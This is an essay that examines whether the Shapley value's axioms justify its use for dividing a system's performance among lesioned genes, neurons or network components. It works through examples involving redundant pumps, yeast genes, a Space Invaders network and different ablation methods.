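# Whether the Shapley axioms suit attribution of outcomes to system components

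## How does damaging a system let us share out its performance?

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a measurable gain, such as money, among the people who produced it together. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in his 1953 paper "A Value for n-Person Games", and it became a central tool of cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what groups can achieve together. Half a century later, neuroscientists and geneticists, followed by machine-learning researchers, began applying the rule to the parts of a brain, an organism or an artificial neural network. They disable the parts in many combinations and measure how well the system works each time. The Shapley value turns these measurements into one number per part, which represents that part's share of the performance.

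Much of the rule's appeal comes from Shapley's proof that it is the only rule that meets the few conditions, or axioms, he set for a division. The proof does not settle whether those conditions make sense for neurons and genes, which have no stake in the division.

### Lesion experiments as a game

A component can be any part of a system that an experimenter can disable separately. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) analyses two biological examples. In yeast, the components were five genes that help a cell copy its DNA past damaged stretches, and performance was survival after exposure to ultraviolet light, relative to normal yeast. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, the components were eight pairs of sensory neurons, which earlier researchers had destroyed by laser in various combinations. Performance was how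 reliably the worm crawled to the point where an attractive chemical was most concentrated, rather than to a control spot on the other side of the plate.

Disabling a component is called ablation; biologists also say lesion or, for genes, knockout. The crudest way to ablate a unit in an artificial network is to set its output to zero. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) took the filters of image-recognition networks as components and held each ablated filter at its average output. In *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*, Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin scrambled the firing of an ablated neuron but kept its average firing rate. The choice of method can change the measurements and every number calculated from them.

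The components left intact in one experiment form a coalition. N is the set of all n components, and the value function v gives the system's performance, v(S), when the components in S are intact and all the others are ablated. It has one value for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions, from v(∅) for the fully ablated system to v(N) for the intact one. As Kaufman and colleagues observe, game theorists call a set of players together with such a function a coalitional game, usually with v(∅) set at zero. The definition does not require the players to want anything, bargain or choose.

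Two quantities can be calculated directly from the table. The marginal contribution of component i to a coalition S that lacks it is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in performance when the experimenter restores i and nothing else. The single-lesion effect of i is v(N) − v(N without i), the loss in performance when the experimenter removes only i from the intact system. This effect is the marginal contribution of i to the coalition of all the other components.

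A system with three components, A, B and C, is enough to show most of what can go wrong. The system works (v = 1) if C and at least one of A and B are intact, and otherwise fails completely (v = 0). For example, A and B could be two pumps, each strong enough to do the job alone, and C the only pipe leading out.

### What a single lesion misses

The single-lesion effects in this system are 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. A and B score 0 because either pump can keep the system working without the other. An investigator who tested only single lesions would conclude that both pumps contribute nothing, although the system fails when both are removed.

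The three effects add up to the full performance of 1 only by coincidence. In a system of two components where either one suffices, the single-lesion effects are both 0, so they account for none of the performance. If the system needs both components, each effect is 1, and together they add up to twice the actual performance.

Kaufman and colleagues note that the great majority of perturbation studies in biology have disabled one element at a time, often with little visible effect. They attribute the small effects in genetics to duplicate genes, alternative pathways and overlapping functions.

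Single lesions can also contradict one another. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a small network to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, against 148 for an agent that picked its moves at random. When they silenced the neurons one by one, losing neuron 0 made almost no difference. When they cut the connections one by one, the most damaging cut was to the loop from neuron 0 back to itself, even though silencing neuron 0 also removes that loop, along with its ten other connections. They then silenced neurons in many combinations and computed Shapley values, and neuron 0 ranked first. In the single lesions, neurons 4 and −5 had seemed harmful because removing either one raised the score, but the Shapley values identified neuron −4 as harmful instead.

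Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions gave biased results. The contradiction between the neuron and its own loop is enough to show that single lesions are unreliable, even without the Shapley value. The claim that neuron 0 deserves first place does depend on accepting the Shapley value as the standard, though Fakhar and Hilgetag also traced the neuron's importance to circuits of mutual inhibition and self-inhibition.

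Something similar happens in real brains. In *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016) describe the Sprague effect, in which damage to the visual cortex on one side impairs vision and a second lesion, in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, partly restores it. So once the cortex is damaged, the superior colliculus makes a negative marginal contribution to vision, whatever its contribution in a healthy brain. Zavaglia and colleagues infer that finding each region's true contribution requires the full set of combinations of intact and injured regions.

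That is right about the evidence, since any row left out might be the one that matters. But a complete table contains 2ⁿ numbers, and an investigator who wants one number per component has to decide how to reduce them to n.

### Averaging over orders

We can share out performance by ablating every component, then restoring them one at a time and crediting each with the change in performance when it returns. In any order, the credits add up to v(N) − v(∅), because each step starts where the last one ended. But how much credit each component gets depends on the order. In the order C, A, B, the system starts working when A returns, so A gets all the credit, whereas B gets it all in the order C, B, A.

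Shapley's answer is to average over all n! orders. With P(R, i) for the set of components that come before i in the order R, the Shapley value of i is

φᵢ(v) = (1/n!) · Σ_R [ v(P(R, i) ∪ {i}) − v(P(R, i)) ]

where the sum runs over every order R. The three-component system has six orders. In four of them (A B C, A C B, B A C and B C A) the system starts working when C comes back. In C A B it starts with A, and in C B A with B. So C gets 4/6, or 2/3, while A and B get 1/6 each.

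Many orders place the same components ahead of i, so one can group them. If a particular coalition S is to come first and i right after it, the members of S can stand in |S|! different orders and the components after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. That gives the subset form:

φᵢ(v) = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S now runs over all coalitions that lack i. With three components the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two. Component A makes a difference to just one coalition, {C}, and so it gets 1/6. Component C makes a difference to {A}, to {B} and to {A, B}, and collects 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3.

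In *Use of multi-perturbation Shapley analysis in lesion studies of functional networks*, Ofir-Geva, Meilijson and colleagues explain the weighting more simply. The Shapley value averages the marginal contributions of i within each coalition size, then averages those averages, giving every size equal weight. Giving every coalition equal weight instead produces a different rule, the Banzhaf index.

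Researchers can rarely measure every combination. Kaufman and colleagues had measurements for 21 of the 32 combinations of yeast genes and 31 of the 256 for the worm. They trained a regression model to predict the rest. Tested on measurements held out one at a time, the model explained about 80 percent of the variance for the yeast and between 65 and 80 percent for the worm, depending on the chemical. Ofir-Geva and colleagues calculate that 13 brain regions give 8,192 coalitions and about six billion orders. Fakhar and Hilgetag drew 1,000 orders at random and averaged over those, which gives an unbiased estimate. Most published Shapley values for biological systems therefore carry some prediction or sampling error, apart from any doubt about the rule itself.

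### The four axioms

Averaging over orders is one of several ways of averaging that look reasonable, and the case for choosing it rests on axioms. In each axiom, φᵢ(v) stands for the share that some as yet unknown rule gives to component i.

- Efficiency: the shares of all components sum to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then i and j get equal shares.
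- Dummy: if i adds the same amount to every coalition that lacks it, then its share is that amount.
- Additivity: for two performance measures v and w on the same components, φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w).

Many authors replace the dummy axiom with a weaker one about null components. A null component never changes v, whichever other components are intact, and the axiom gives it a share of zero. Ghorbani and Zou's example is a neuron whose parameters are all zero. A dummy component changes v by the same amount whichever other components are intact, so a null component is a dummy whose amount is zero. If a fourth component D raised the performance of the three-component system by 0.2 in every coalition, D would be a dummy with a share of 0.2. Given efficiency and additivity, the two axioms are equivalent, because we can split D's constant 0.2 off as a separate game in which every other component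 is null, and D's share of that game must then be 0.2 by efficiency.

A component can have a single-lesion effect of zero without being null. Lesioning A alone has no effect, but A changes v when C is the only other intact component. An experimenter has to check every row to show that a component is null.

The axioms' names vary in the literature. Fakhar and Hilgetag use "additivity" for what game theorists call efficiency, and their axioms do not include additivity in the game theorists' sense. Shapley listed three axioms, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* reproduces. The first combined efficiency and the null-component condition, and the other two were symmetry and additivity.

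Shapley proved in 1953 that the average over orders is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms in every game, for any number of components.

In the small example, no component is a dummy, so the dummy axiom does not directly constrain the shares. A and B are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them the same share, x, and efficiency leaves 1 − 2x for C. Shares of 0, 0 and 1 satisfy all three axioms, and so do shares of one third each. Additivity fixes x at 1/6, which is easiest to see by describing the same game in a second way.

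### Dividends, and why the rule is unique

The dividend of a set of components is the part of v that belongs to the set jointly and to none of its smaller subsets. One computes it from the bottom up. The dividend of the empty set is v(∅). For any larger set S, take v(S) and subtract the dividends of all its smaller subsets:

d(S) = v(S) − Σ d(T), with the sum over all T that are proper subsets of S

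Adding the dividends of all subsets of S gives back v(S), so the dividends contain the same information as the original table. The dividends for the three-component system are as follows.

| Coalition S | v(S) | Dividend d(S) |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 0 | 0 |
| A, C | 1 | 1 |
| B, C | 1 | 1 |
| A, B, C | 1 | −1 |

The −1 in the last row corrects for the overlap between the pairs AC and BC. It does not mean that the three components interfere with one another. Either pair can run the system, so their dividends add up to 2, but the intact system's performance is only 1.

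The Shapley value splits every dividend equally among the members of its set:

φᵢ(v) = Σ d(S)/|S|, with the sum over all S that contain i

This gives A 1/2 from the pair AC and −1/3 from the triple, for a total of 1/6. C is in both pairs, so it gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3.

The axioms allow only one rule, which splits each dividend equally among the members of its set. Each dividend d(S) can be treated as a separate game whose value is d(S) when every member of S is intact and 0 otherwise. Components outside S never affect this value, so they are null and get zero. The members of S are interchangeable, since the value is 0 when any one of them is missing, so symmetry gives them equal shares. By efficiency, those shares sum to d(S), so each is d(S)/|S|. The full game is the sum of these games plus the constant v(∅), so by additivity each component's total share is the sum of its shares in the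 separate games. The constant adds nothing to any share, because every component is null with respect to a constant.

Someone who studies a single system might object that these little games are fictions, since no one has built the machine that works only when A, B and C are all intact. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, partly answers this objection. He proved that it is enough to apply the axioms to the games generated by adding and subtracting the subgames of v itself. In lesion terms, a subgame is the same system with some components permanently out of action. Permanently ablating B leaves a system that works exactly when A and C are both intact, which is the little game behind the dividend of AC. Ablating A instead gives the game behind BC. Adding these two games and subtracting the original v gives the game for the triple. Every subgame used in the proof can therefore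 be measured on the one system, but the sums and differences are arithmetic on those measurements, and no experiment on the system corresponds to them directly.

The same bookkeeping applies to real data from yeast. Kaufman and colleagues computed the dividends and kept only the large ones, to get a formula that a biologist could read. They kept six sets of genes, all of which include *RAD18*. The dividends for the pairs are 0.26 for *RAD18* and *REV3*, 0.17 for *RAD18* and *RAD24*, and 0.12 for *RAD18* and *ELG1*. The dividends for the triples are 0.20 for *RAD18*, *REV3* and *RAD24*, 0.15 for *RAD18*, *REV3* and *ELG1*, and 0.10 for *RAD18*, *RAD24* and *ELG1*. The six dividends sum to 1. Splitting each one equally among the genes in its set gives *RAD18* 0.425, *REV3* about 0.25, *RAD24* about 0.19 and *ELG1* about 0.14. The shortened formula omits a fifth gene, *CTF18*, which has a share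 of about 4 percent in the full analysis.

In the shortened formula, losing *RAD18* reduces performance to zero, yet its share is less than half because it splits its joint 0.26 with *REV3* equally. This equal split comes from the additivity and symmetry axioms, not from the survival counts. Additivity lets us consider the pair apart from everything else *RAD18* does, and symmetry then requires equal shares because losing either gene removes the whole 0.26.

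### From economics to lesion data

In 2004, Alon Keinan, Ben Sandbank, Claus Hilgetag, Isaac Meilijson and Eytan Ruppin extended the Shapley value from payoffs to lesions in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*. To solve the problem that single lesions leave open, they needed a way to summarize a table of many lesions, and they took one from game theory. They named their method multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis and described it as "axiomatic, scalable, and rigorous". They tried it on a computer model of the neural circuit that drives swimming in the lamprey, an eel-like fish, and on data from cats in which experimenters had temporarily switched off brain regions by cooling them.

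Researchers who adopted the Shapley value also adopted the word "fair." In their later paper, Saggie-Wexler and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2004 paper, call the Shapley value the unique fair division of the game's worth among the system's elements. Kaufman and colleagues use it as the "unique fair measure" of each element's contribution, and prefer it to standard machine-learning tools because it has a solid axiomatic basis and gives a single answer. The argument is that the axioms define fair sharing and only one rule satisfies them. Ghorbani and Zou make this definition explicit when they write that the Shapley value is an equitable way to share a reward, where equitable means that it satisfies the listed properties. In this sense, calling the shares of a network's filters fair only means that they satisfy the axioms, so their fairness can't also be a reason to adopt the axioms.

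Each Shapley axiom is easy to defend when people share a cost. Fakhar and Hilgetag give the example of colleagues who share an office energy bill. An equal split may be unfair because some use more energy than others; the heaviest user should pay the most, and someone who used nothing should pay nothing. They add that this fairness makes the allocation stable. The shares must sum to the bill because all of it has to be paid. Two people with the same habits would resent different charges, and the one who used nothing could refuse to pay. Ofir-Geva and colleagues apply this picture to stroke patients almost word for word, asking how to share the "total revenue" fairly among brain regions. But a brain region receives no revenue and will not leave if its share is too small, and the analysis does not require anyone to pay anyone else.

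Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, also describes the value without mentioning fairness, as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, similarly calls it an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects in a game. The 1967 description carries over to lesions fairly well, because an experimenter can ablate components at random and record what each restoration adds. But it leaves open how likely each coalition should be, and different probabilities give different shares. The axioms were supposed to settle that choice, but people accepted them as terms for dividing a payoff among claimants. Components make no claims, so we need a separate reason to hold their shares to the same terms.

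## Is additivity a requirement or a convenience?

Additivity fixed each pump's share at 1/6, which the other three axioms had not determined. Anyone who reports 1/6 therefore relies on additivity and needs a reason to accept it that applies to pumps and neurons as well as to people.

### Adding two performance measures

To add two games, an experimenter takes two performance measures on the same components and adds the scores coalition by coalition, so that (v + w)(S) = v(S) + w(S). In the worm data, worms with a given set of neurons destroyed had a separate score for each attractant, including serotonin, chlorine, cyclic AMP and biotin. Kaufman and colleagues arranged the shares in a matrix with one row per attractant and one column per pair of neurons. The pair called ASE ranked first for every attractant. By additivity, ASE's share of the four scores added together is the sum of the four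 entries in its column.

Kaufman and colleagues rescaled the shares to sum to one for each attractant. Adding the rescaled shares is right for a total that counts every attractant equally, but not for the total of the raw scores, where an attractant that the intact worm finds easily counts for more. Additivity holds for both totals, so it doesn't determine which weights to use.

Many performance measures, such as a network's accuracy on a set of test images, are averages. Additivity applies to these too. If we split v into m equal parts, the shares of the parts must add up to the share of the whole, so each part's share is 1/m of it. A filter's share of the accuracy on 1,000 images is therefore the average of its shares on the individual images. The best argument for the axiom does not rely on fairness. It is that without this property, the result would depend on whether the analyst averaged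 the scores before or after computing the shares, and nothing about the network would justify choosing either order.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, defend the axiom differently. They argue that attribution forces a linear description onto a function that may not be linear, so it should at least preserve whatever linear structure the function has. But they also show that additivity in v need not be additivity in the machine. In their example, a model has two input features, x and y, and outputs y². In nearly all the data, x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, but in one rare case both are 5. They define v(S) as the average output over the cases that match the known features. In the rare case, knowing x is enough to identify the case, so x gets 11.25 of the 22.5 to be shared, even though the formula never uses x.

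Now suppose the model outputs y² + x. Analysing each term separately, with only its own variable as a player, attributes 22.5 to y and 4 to x, while analysing them together attributes 13.25 to each variable. The Shapley value is still additive here, but the combined value function is not the sum of the two one-variable games. Before adding up the shares of two modules, an analyst has to check that their value functions add up to the combined one.

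### What the axiom rules out

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues object that the sum of two games has no particular meaning. They quote Osborne and Rubinstein's 1994 game theory textbook, which describes additivity as "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms, symmetry and dummy.

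When the players are people, bargaining can break additivity. Suppose one job needs A and B, a second job needs B and C, and each pays 1. Taken separately, each job gives its two workers 1/2, so additivity gives B a total of 1 and the others 1/2 each. But when the two jobs are negotiated together, A and C can jointly refuse to work with B unless each of the three gets 2/3, an option they don't have in either job alone.

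Additivity suits components better than people in one respect, because components can't change their behavior in response to two jobs being added together. If A, B and C are neurons and the jobs are two tests, the total is the sum of two sets of scores, and adding them doesn't affect any neuron. Additivity does depend on whether the tests themselves interact. *Additive rules for the quasi-linear bargaining problem* motivates additivity for problems that split into two sub-problems "which do not interact at all", and testing a worm with each attractant on a separate plate fits that description. Testing it with both attractants on one plate would produce a third score, which need not be the sum of the other two.

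Kumar and colleagues also describe a rule that additivity excludes, though it satisfies the other axioms. The rule gives each dummy its own worth and splits the rest equally among the other components. The two-job system has no dummies, so each component gets a third of the total of 2, or 2/3. Yet on each job separately, B's share is at least as large as any other component's, and A and C each get nothing from one of the jobs.

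Kumar and colleagues use "dummy" to mean a null component, whose own worth is zero. With that definition, the rule fails even for a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. The rule gives every input that makes any difference the same share, whatever its weight, whereas the Shapley value gives each input its weight times its distance from its average. Counting constant contributors as dummies too, and giving them their own worth, would fix the linear case, but the rule would still fail when components interact even slightly. If A always adds 10 and B always adds 1, except that together they produce an extra 0.01, neither is a dummy, so the rule gives each of them 5.505, while their Shapley values are 10.005 and 1.005.

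Kumar and colleagues grant that additivity seems necessary for additive models, but they argue that the Shapley value is uninformative for models that are not additive. Their example is a model that multiplies d independent inputs, each with an average of zero. If any input is unknown, the expected output is zero, so only the full coalition has any value, and every input gets 1/d of the output whatever its size. With inputs of 100, 0.1 and 2, the output is 20 and each share is about 6.67. But raising the second input by 0.1 doubles the output to 40, while raising the first by the same amount increases it only to 20.02.

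That is a good reason not to use the shares to decide which input to change. But I don't think it counts against additivity, because the inputs are interchangeable in this game, so symmetry and efficiency alone imply the equal split.

 

The table of coalitions records only what happens when an input is known or unknown. It contains no information about small changes, so no rule for sharing out v could recover any.

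### The choice of scale

A more serious difficulty is that adding scores presupposes that a point is worth the same wherever on the scale it falls. Consider three components with these scores:

| Intact components | v | √v |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A, C | 4 | 2 |
| B, C | 6 | 2.45 |
| A, B, C | 7 | 2.65 |

The score for A and B together is missing because it adds the same amount to both their shares and drops out of the comparison. With three components, the gap between the two Shapley values is

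φ_A − φ_B = ½[v(A) − v(B)] + ½[v(AC) − v(BC)]

On the original scale, the gap between A and B is ½(1 − 2) = −0.5, so B outranks A. After taking square roots, it is ½(1 − 0.45), or about 0.28, so A outranks B. The square root keeps the coalitions in the same order, but it shrinks B's lead with C present, where scores are high, and leaves A's lead unchanged when each component is used alone. The Banzhaf index gives the same gap in a three-component game, so the ranking would still reverse under that index.

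Researchers face this choice whenever they measure a classifier. Suppose that, on one two-way decision, the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.60 with only A intact, 0.52 with only B, 0.98 with A and C, and 0.99 with B and C. Measured by probability, A's Shapley value is 0.035 higher than B's. Measured by log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, B's is about 0.19 higher, because log-odds stretch the scale near 0 and 1. Measured by accuracy, the two values are equal, because the network picks the right answer in all four cases.

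Sometimes the purpose of the attribution determines which scale to use. If every wrong answer is equally bad, it makes sense to add up accuracy. If the components supply independent pieces of evidence, log-odds are more natural, because each piece then adds a fixed amount. For survival data, the choice of scale can determine whether two genes interact. Suppose two genes each multiply a cell's chance of survival by ten, from 0.01 with neither to 1 with both. Each gene is then a dummy on a logarithmic scale and the pair has no dividend, whereas the pair has a dividend of 0.81 on the plain scale.

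Some rankings of components are the same on every scale that preserves the order of the coalitions' scores. If replacing B with A never lowers a coalition's score, then A's Shapley value is at least as large as B's on every such scale. An investigator can check this condition in the table of coalition scores before deciding whether to take logarithms.

### Reaching the same rule without additivity

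Rejecting additivity as an axiom is not enough to rule out the Shapley value. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity* (Young 1982) replaces both additivity and the dummy axiom with strong monotonicity, which requires that a player's share not fall if the player's marginal contributions to all coalitions rise or stay the same. The proof uses only a weaker condition, that a player's share depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with efficiency and symmetry, so additivity follows from these three axioms.

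For example, we can find pump A's share without adding the shares of two games. The pump system has dividends of 1 for AC, 1 for BC and −1 for ABC. A is not in BC, so deleting that dividend leaves A's marginal contributions unchanged, and A's share has to stay the same. The remaining game is a system that works only when A and C are intact and B is ablated. B now appears only in the ABC dividend, so we can likewise delete AC without changing B's share. That leaves a game with a total of −1 in which all three components are interchangeable, so B gets −1/3. B therefore also gets −1/3 in the game with dividends for AC and ABC. That game has a total of 0, so A and C split the remaining 1/3 equally and A gets 1/6.

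The same example shows what Young's condition means for a machine. In the original system B is a spare pump, and in the altered one it is a fault that stops the flow. In both systems A makes a difference in the same circumstances, when C is intact and B is not, so Young's condition gives A the same share. This makes sense without appeal to incentives if the question is how much difference A makes across the possible states of damage. It is less compelling if the question is what explains the performance of the intact system, because the altered system doesn't work when intact.

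In *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, Basteck and Huettner (2023) find it potentially counterintuitive that a player's share should depend only on that player's marginal contributions, especially when the value of the full coalition changes dramatically. They keep efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom but replace additivity with two conditions against manipulation. First, a group cannot raise its total share by shifting value among its subgroups if its own value and outsiders' contributions stay the same. Second, a group cannot gain from a drop in its own value if every other coalition's value is unchanged. For any number of players other than two, only the Shapley value satisfies all five conditions.

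One of their examples concerns advertising by search, display and email. The managers of search and email relabel 12 points of their joint success as the work of email alone. If email's synergy with display stays the same, the combined Shapley share of search and email does not change. If the relabelling also reduces that synergy, their combined share rises by 2 points. If a stricter condition also blocked the second relabelling, the only rule that satisfied it along with efficiency and symmetry would be equal division among all players.

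Components don't manipulate anything, and Basteck and Huettner concede that it is implausible for features to "become active". They attribute the motive to the modeler instead. A pharmaceutical company, for example, might want the treatment features in a health model to look important, and could redesign those features to shift credit among them. So the condition still matters for components, as a safeguard against the person doing the analysis. But it doesn't stop that person from choosing between probability and log-odds, or from counting a copied variable as an extra player, which Kumar and colleagues show can change the shares. Young's condition doesn't protect against a change of scale either, since marginal contributions are differences on a scale.

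### Giving up additivity to save measurements

Some recent work weakens the requirements to reduce the number of measurements. *ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that needs at most 2n + 2 measurements for n components instead of 2ⁿ, which for 13 brain regions means 28 instead of 8,192. For each component, the rule averages the gain from restoring it to the fully ablated system and the loss from removing it from the intact one. It then divides whatever is left over equally among the components with a nonzero gain or loss. Rules that divide a leftover equally are called equal-surplus rules.

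Hiraki and colleagues restrict differential marginality, an axiom related to additivity. It requires that if v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) is the same in two games for every coalition S containing neither i nor j, then the difference between the shares of i and j must also be the same in both games. The Shapley value always satisfies this axiom, but the new rule satisfies it only when the same components qualify for the leftover in both games and i and j are among them.

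On housing and credit data, the rule came close to exact Shapley values and compared well with common sampling methods. It equals the Shapley values if components interact only in pairs. When three or more components interact, it can give strange results. Hiraki and colleagues construct a four-player game in which one player never lowers any coalition's score but still gets −0.05.

The pumps are another hard case. Restoring pump A to the fully ablated system has no effect, and neither does removing it from the intact system, so A gets zero. B gets zero for the same reason, and the pipe gets the full 1, as in the single-lesion experiment. If we apply the rule to the three dividends separately and add the results, A and B get 1/6 each and the pipe gets 2/3.

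## Must the shares add up when a fully ablated system does nothing meaningful?

With the pumps and the pipe, the total was clear because the fully ablated system moves no water. But a neural network with every unit disabled still produces an output that an experimenter can score. Whether the shares should add up depends on what that score means and on why anyone wants a fixed total.

### Budgets and completeness

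When colleagues split an energy bill, efficiency requires their shares to add up to exactly the amount of the bill. The same requirement makes sense for machine parts if someone has something real to divide, such as a maintenance fund that an operator wants to spend in proportion to each part's contribution. If the operator used single-lesion effects as the shares, the fund would go unspent when two parts back each other up. Where the effects are positive, the operator could rescale them to add up to the fund, but each performance measure would need its own scaling factor, so the rescaled shares would no longer be additive. Shapley values add up to v(N) − v(∅) without rescaling. But the operator needs only proportions, and the size of the fund, which is in dollars, has nothing to do with v(N) − v(∅).

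The other reason to want a fixed total is completeness. If an analyst credits a network's filters with 50 of its 74 points of accuracy, a reader will ask what accounts for the other 24. Efficiency leaves no remainder, and it prevents the double counting that single-lesion effects can produce.

Efficiency is a weak check on an explanation, though, because exact Shapley values always satisfy it, however badly the analyst chose the components. Fakhar and Hilgetag lesioned only the network that chose the moves in Space Invaders, not the separate network that compressed each game frame into six numbers. The shares of the first network's parts add up to the full gap in score, although that network could not play properly without the second. Similarly, Kaufman and colleagues analysed only eight of the sixteen pairs of neurons in the worm's chemical-sensing system. A correct sum shows that every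 listed component's share was counted and the arithmetic is right, but not that the list is complete.

### What the empty system scores

Kaufman and colleagues follow the game theorists' convention that v(∅) is zero, so that the shares sum to v(N). This is harmless if the analyst measures the fully ablated system and subtracts its score from every row, since subtracting a constant doesn't change any share. Writing 0 in the fully ablated system's row without adjusting the others is a mistake, because that row enters each component's share with a weight of 1/n, through the orders in which that component is restored first. In a system of ten components whose true empty score is 50, writing 0 instead would raise every share by 5. The ranking would stay the same, but a null component would get 5 points instead of 0.

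For the worm, zero is at least a natural starting point, because a worm wandering at random would reach the attractant and the control spot about equally often. But a worm that has lost all eight pairs still has the other eight, so it may not wander at random.

How much error comes from treating v(∅) as zero depends on the classifier. Ghorbani and Zou also write that the shares sum to the full performance, which assumes that v(∅) is zero. When they hold every filter at its average output, the network has to give the same answer for every image. For Inception-v3, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, that answer is right about once in a thousand times, so the error is tiny. They also trained SqueezeNet to classify celebrity faces as male or female, with 98 percent accuracy. The test set was split 60 to 40 between the two classes, so a constant answer is right 60 or 40 percent of the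 time. The filters' shares therefore sum to 38 or 58 percentage points, not 98, depending on which answer the empty network gives.

The Space Invaders network is harder to interpret. Fakhar and Hilgetag state that the shares sum to the intact score of 337, and that an element with a share of 80 therefore accounts for 23 percent of the performance. That is right only if the fully lesioned network scores zero. Another possible baseline is the random agent's score of 148. *Atari-5* (2022) lists it among the standard reference scores for putting results from different Atari games on a common scale. From that baseline, there are 189 points to share, and a share of 80 is 42 percent of the total.

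But a wholly lesioned network isn't a random agent either. No signal reaches its output units, so it presumably repeats one action for the whole game. It scores zero if that action never fires the cannon, but could score surprisingly well if it does. In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which describes a test bed of Atari games, the best single repeated action scored 245 on Space Invaders, against 156 for random play under that paper's playing conditions. With a baseline of 245, a share of 80 would be 87 percent of the total.

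Another experiment by Fakhar and Hilgetag gives an indirect estimate of the wholly lesioned network's score. They fed the same network noise in place of the game frames, and it scored 175. When they repeated the Shapley analysis on this blinded network, no connection had a considerable share. Once every connection is cut, the input can't affect the score, so the blinded and sighted networks must have the same v(∅). If the blinded network's shares sum to almost nothing, v(∅) is about 175. The sighted network's shares would then sum to about 162, and 80 would be roughly half of that. The inference is loose, because 51 connections with 3.4 points each would also add up to about 175 without any standing out. Reporting the exact score would take no new experiment, since each of the 1,000 sampled orders includes the wholly lesioned network.

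In some games, even the sign of the total depends on the baseline. On Journey Escape, one of the learning agents in *The Arcade Learning Environment* averaged −8,441, random play averaged −18,202, and an agent that did nothing scored 0. The shares of the learning agent's parts would sum to 9,761 if its fully ablated version played at random, and to −8,441 if it did nothing.

### Different ablations, different totals

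The empty system also depends on what replaces a component's output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the usual choices. Zero ablation replaces the output with zero, mean ablation with its average, and resample ablation with its value on another randomly chosen input. The paper also introduces optimal ablation, which replaces the output with the constant that harms the network's performance least.

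The four differ even in a system with a single component. Suppose a unit takes the value 1 or 3, each half the time, and the network outputs the square of that value, so 1 or 9. Performance is minus the average squared difference from the intact network's output, so v(N) is zero.

| Ablation | Replacement value | v(∅) | Total to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −41 | 41 |
| Resample | 1 or 3, at random | −32 | 32 |
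| Mean | 2 | −17 | 17 |
| Optimal | √5, about 2.24 | −16 | 16 |

Since there is only one component, efficiency gives it the whole total, which is 41, 32, 17 or 16. All four attributions satisfy the axiom, so it provides no reason to prefer one over the others.

The differences are also large in real networks. Li and Janson ablated parts of GPT-2-small, a language model, one at a time on sentences in which the model has to name the person who received something. For the median part, optimal ablation caused 11 percent of the performance loss caused by zero ablation, 18 percent of that caused by resampling and 33 percent of that caused by mean ablation. These were single ablations, but a Shapley analysis would use the same replacement values for every combination of ablated parts.

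Li and Janson explain the gap by separating two effects of ablation. Replacing a component's output deletes information about the input. It may also insert false information, which they call spoofing, so that the network processes the input as if it were a different one or enters a state that did not occur in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes how this happens in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. All its components read from and write to a common stream of numbers, so zeroing a component that is irrelevant to the task can disturb later components that are relevant. The paper's method had to keep more components under zero ablation to maintain good performance. An irrelevant component may therefore not be null under zero ablation, and it can receive a share for the disturbance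 that its removal causes.

Optimal ablation is arguably the right standard for measuring how well the network could do without the component's information. No replacement that ignores the input can do better on average, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses from fixed values and so can't be lower than the lowest of them. However, the best constant for one component can depend on which others are missing, so an analyst who wants optimal ablation in every coalition has to run a separate optimization for each one. Using a single constant per component gives up the guarantee in most coalitions.

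Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) propose a different standard in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*. They work with inputs to a network instead of internal components, but the arithmetic is the same. In their example, the output is w(p − 2)(q − 3), with p = 3 and q = 4, so the output is w. If 2 replaces a missing p and 3 replaces a missing q, the output with both missing is 0 and each input gets w/2. If 1 replaces either input when it is missing, the output with both missing is 2w, and the shares become −w for p and 0 for q. The shares then add up to −w instead of w.

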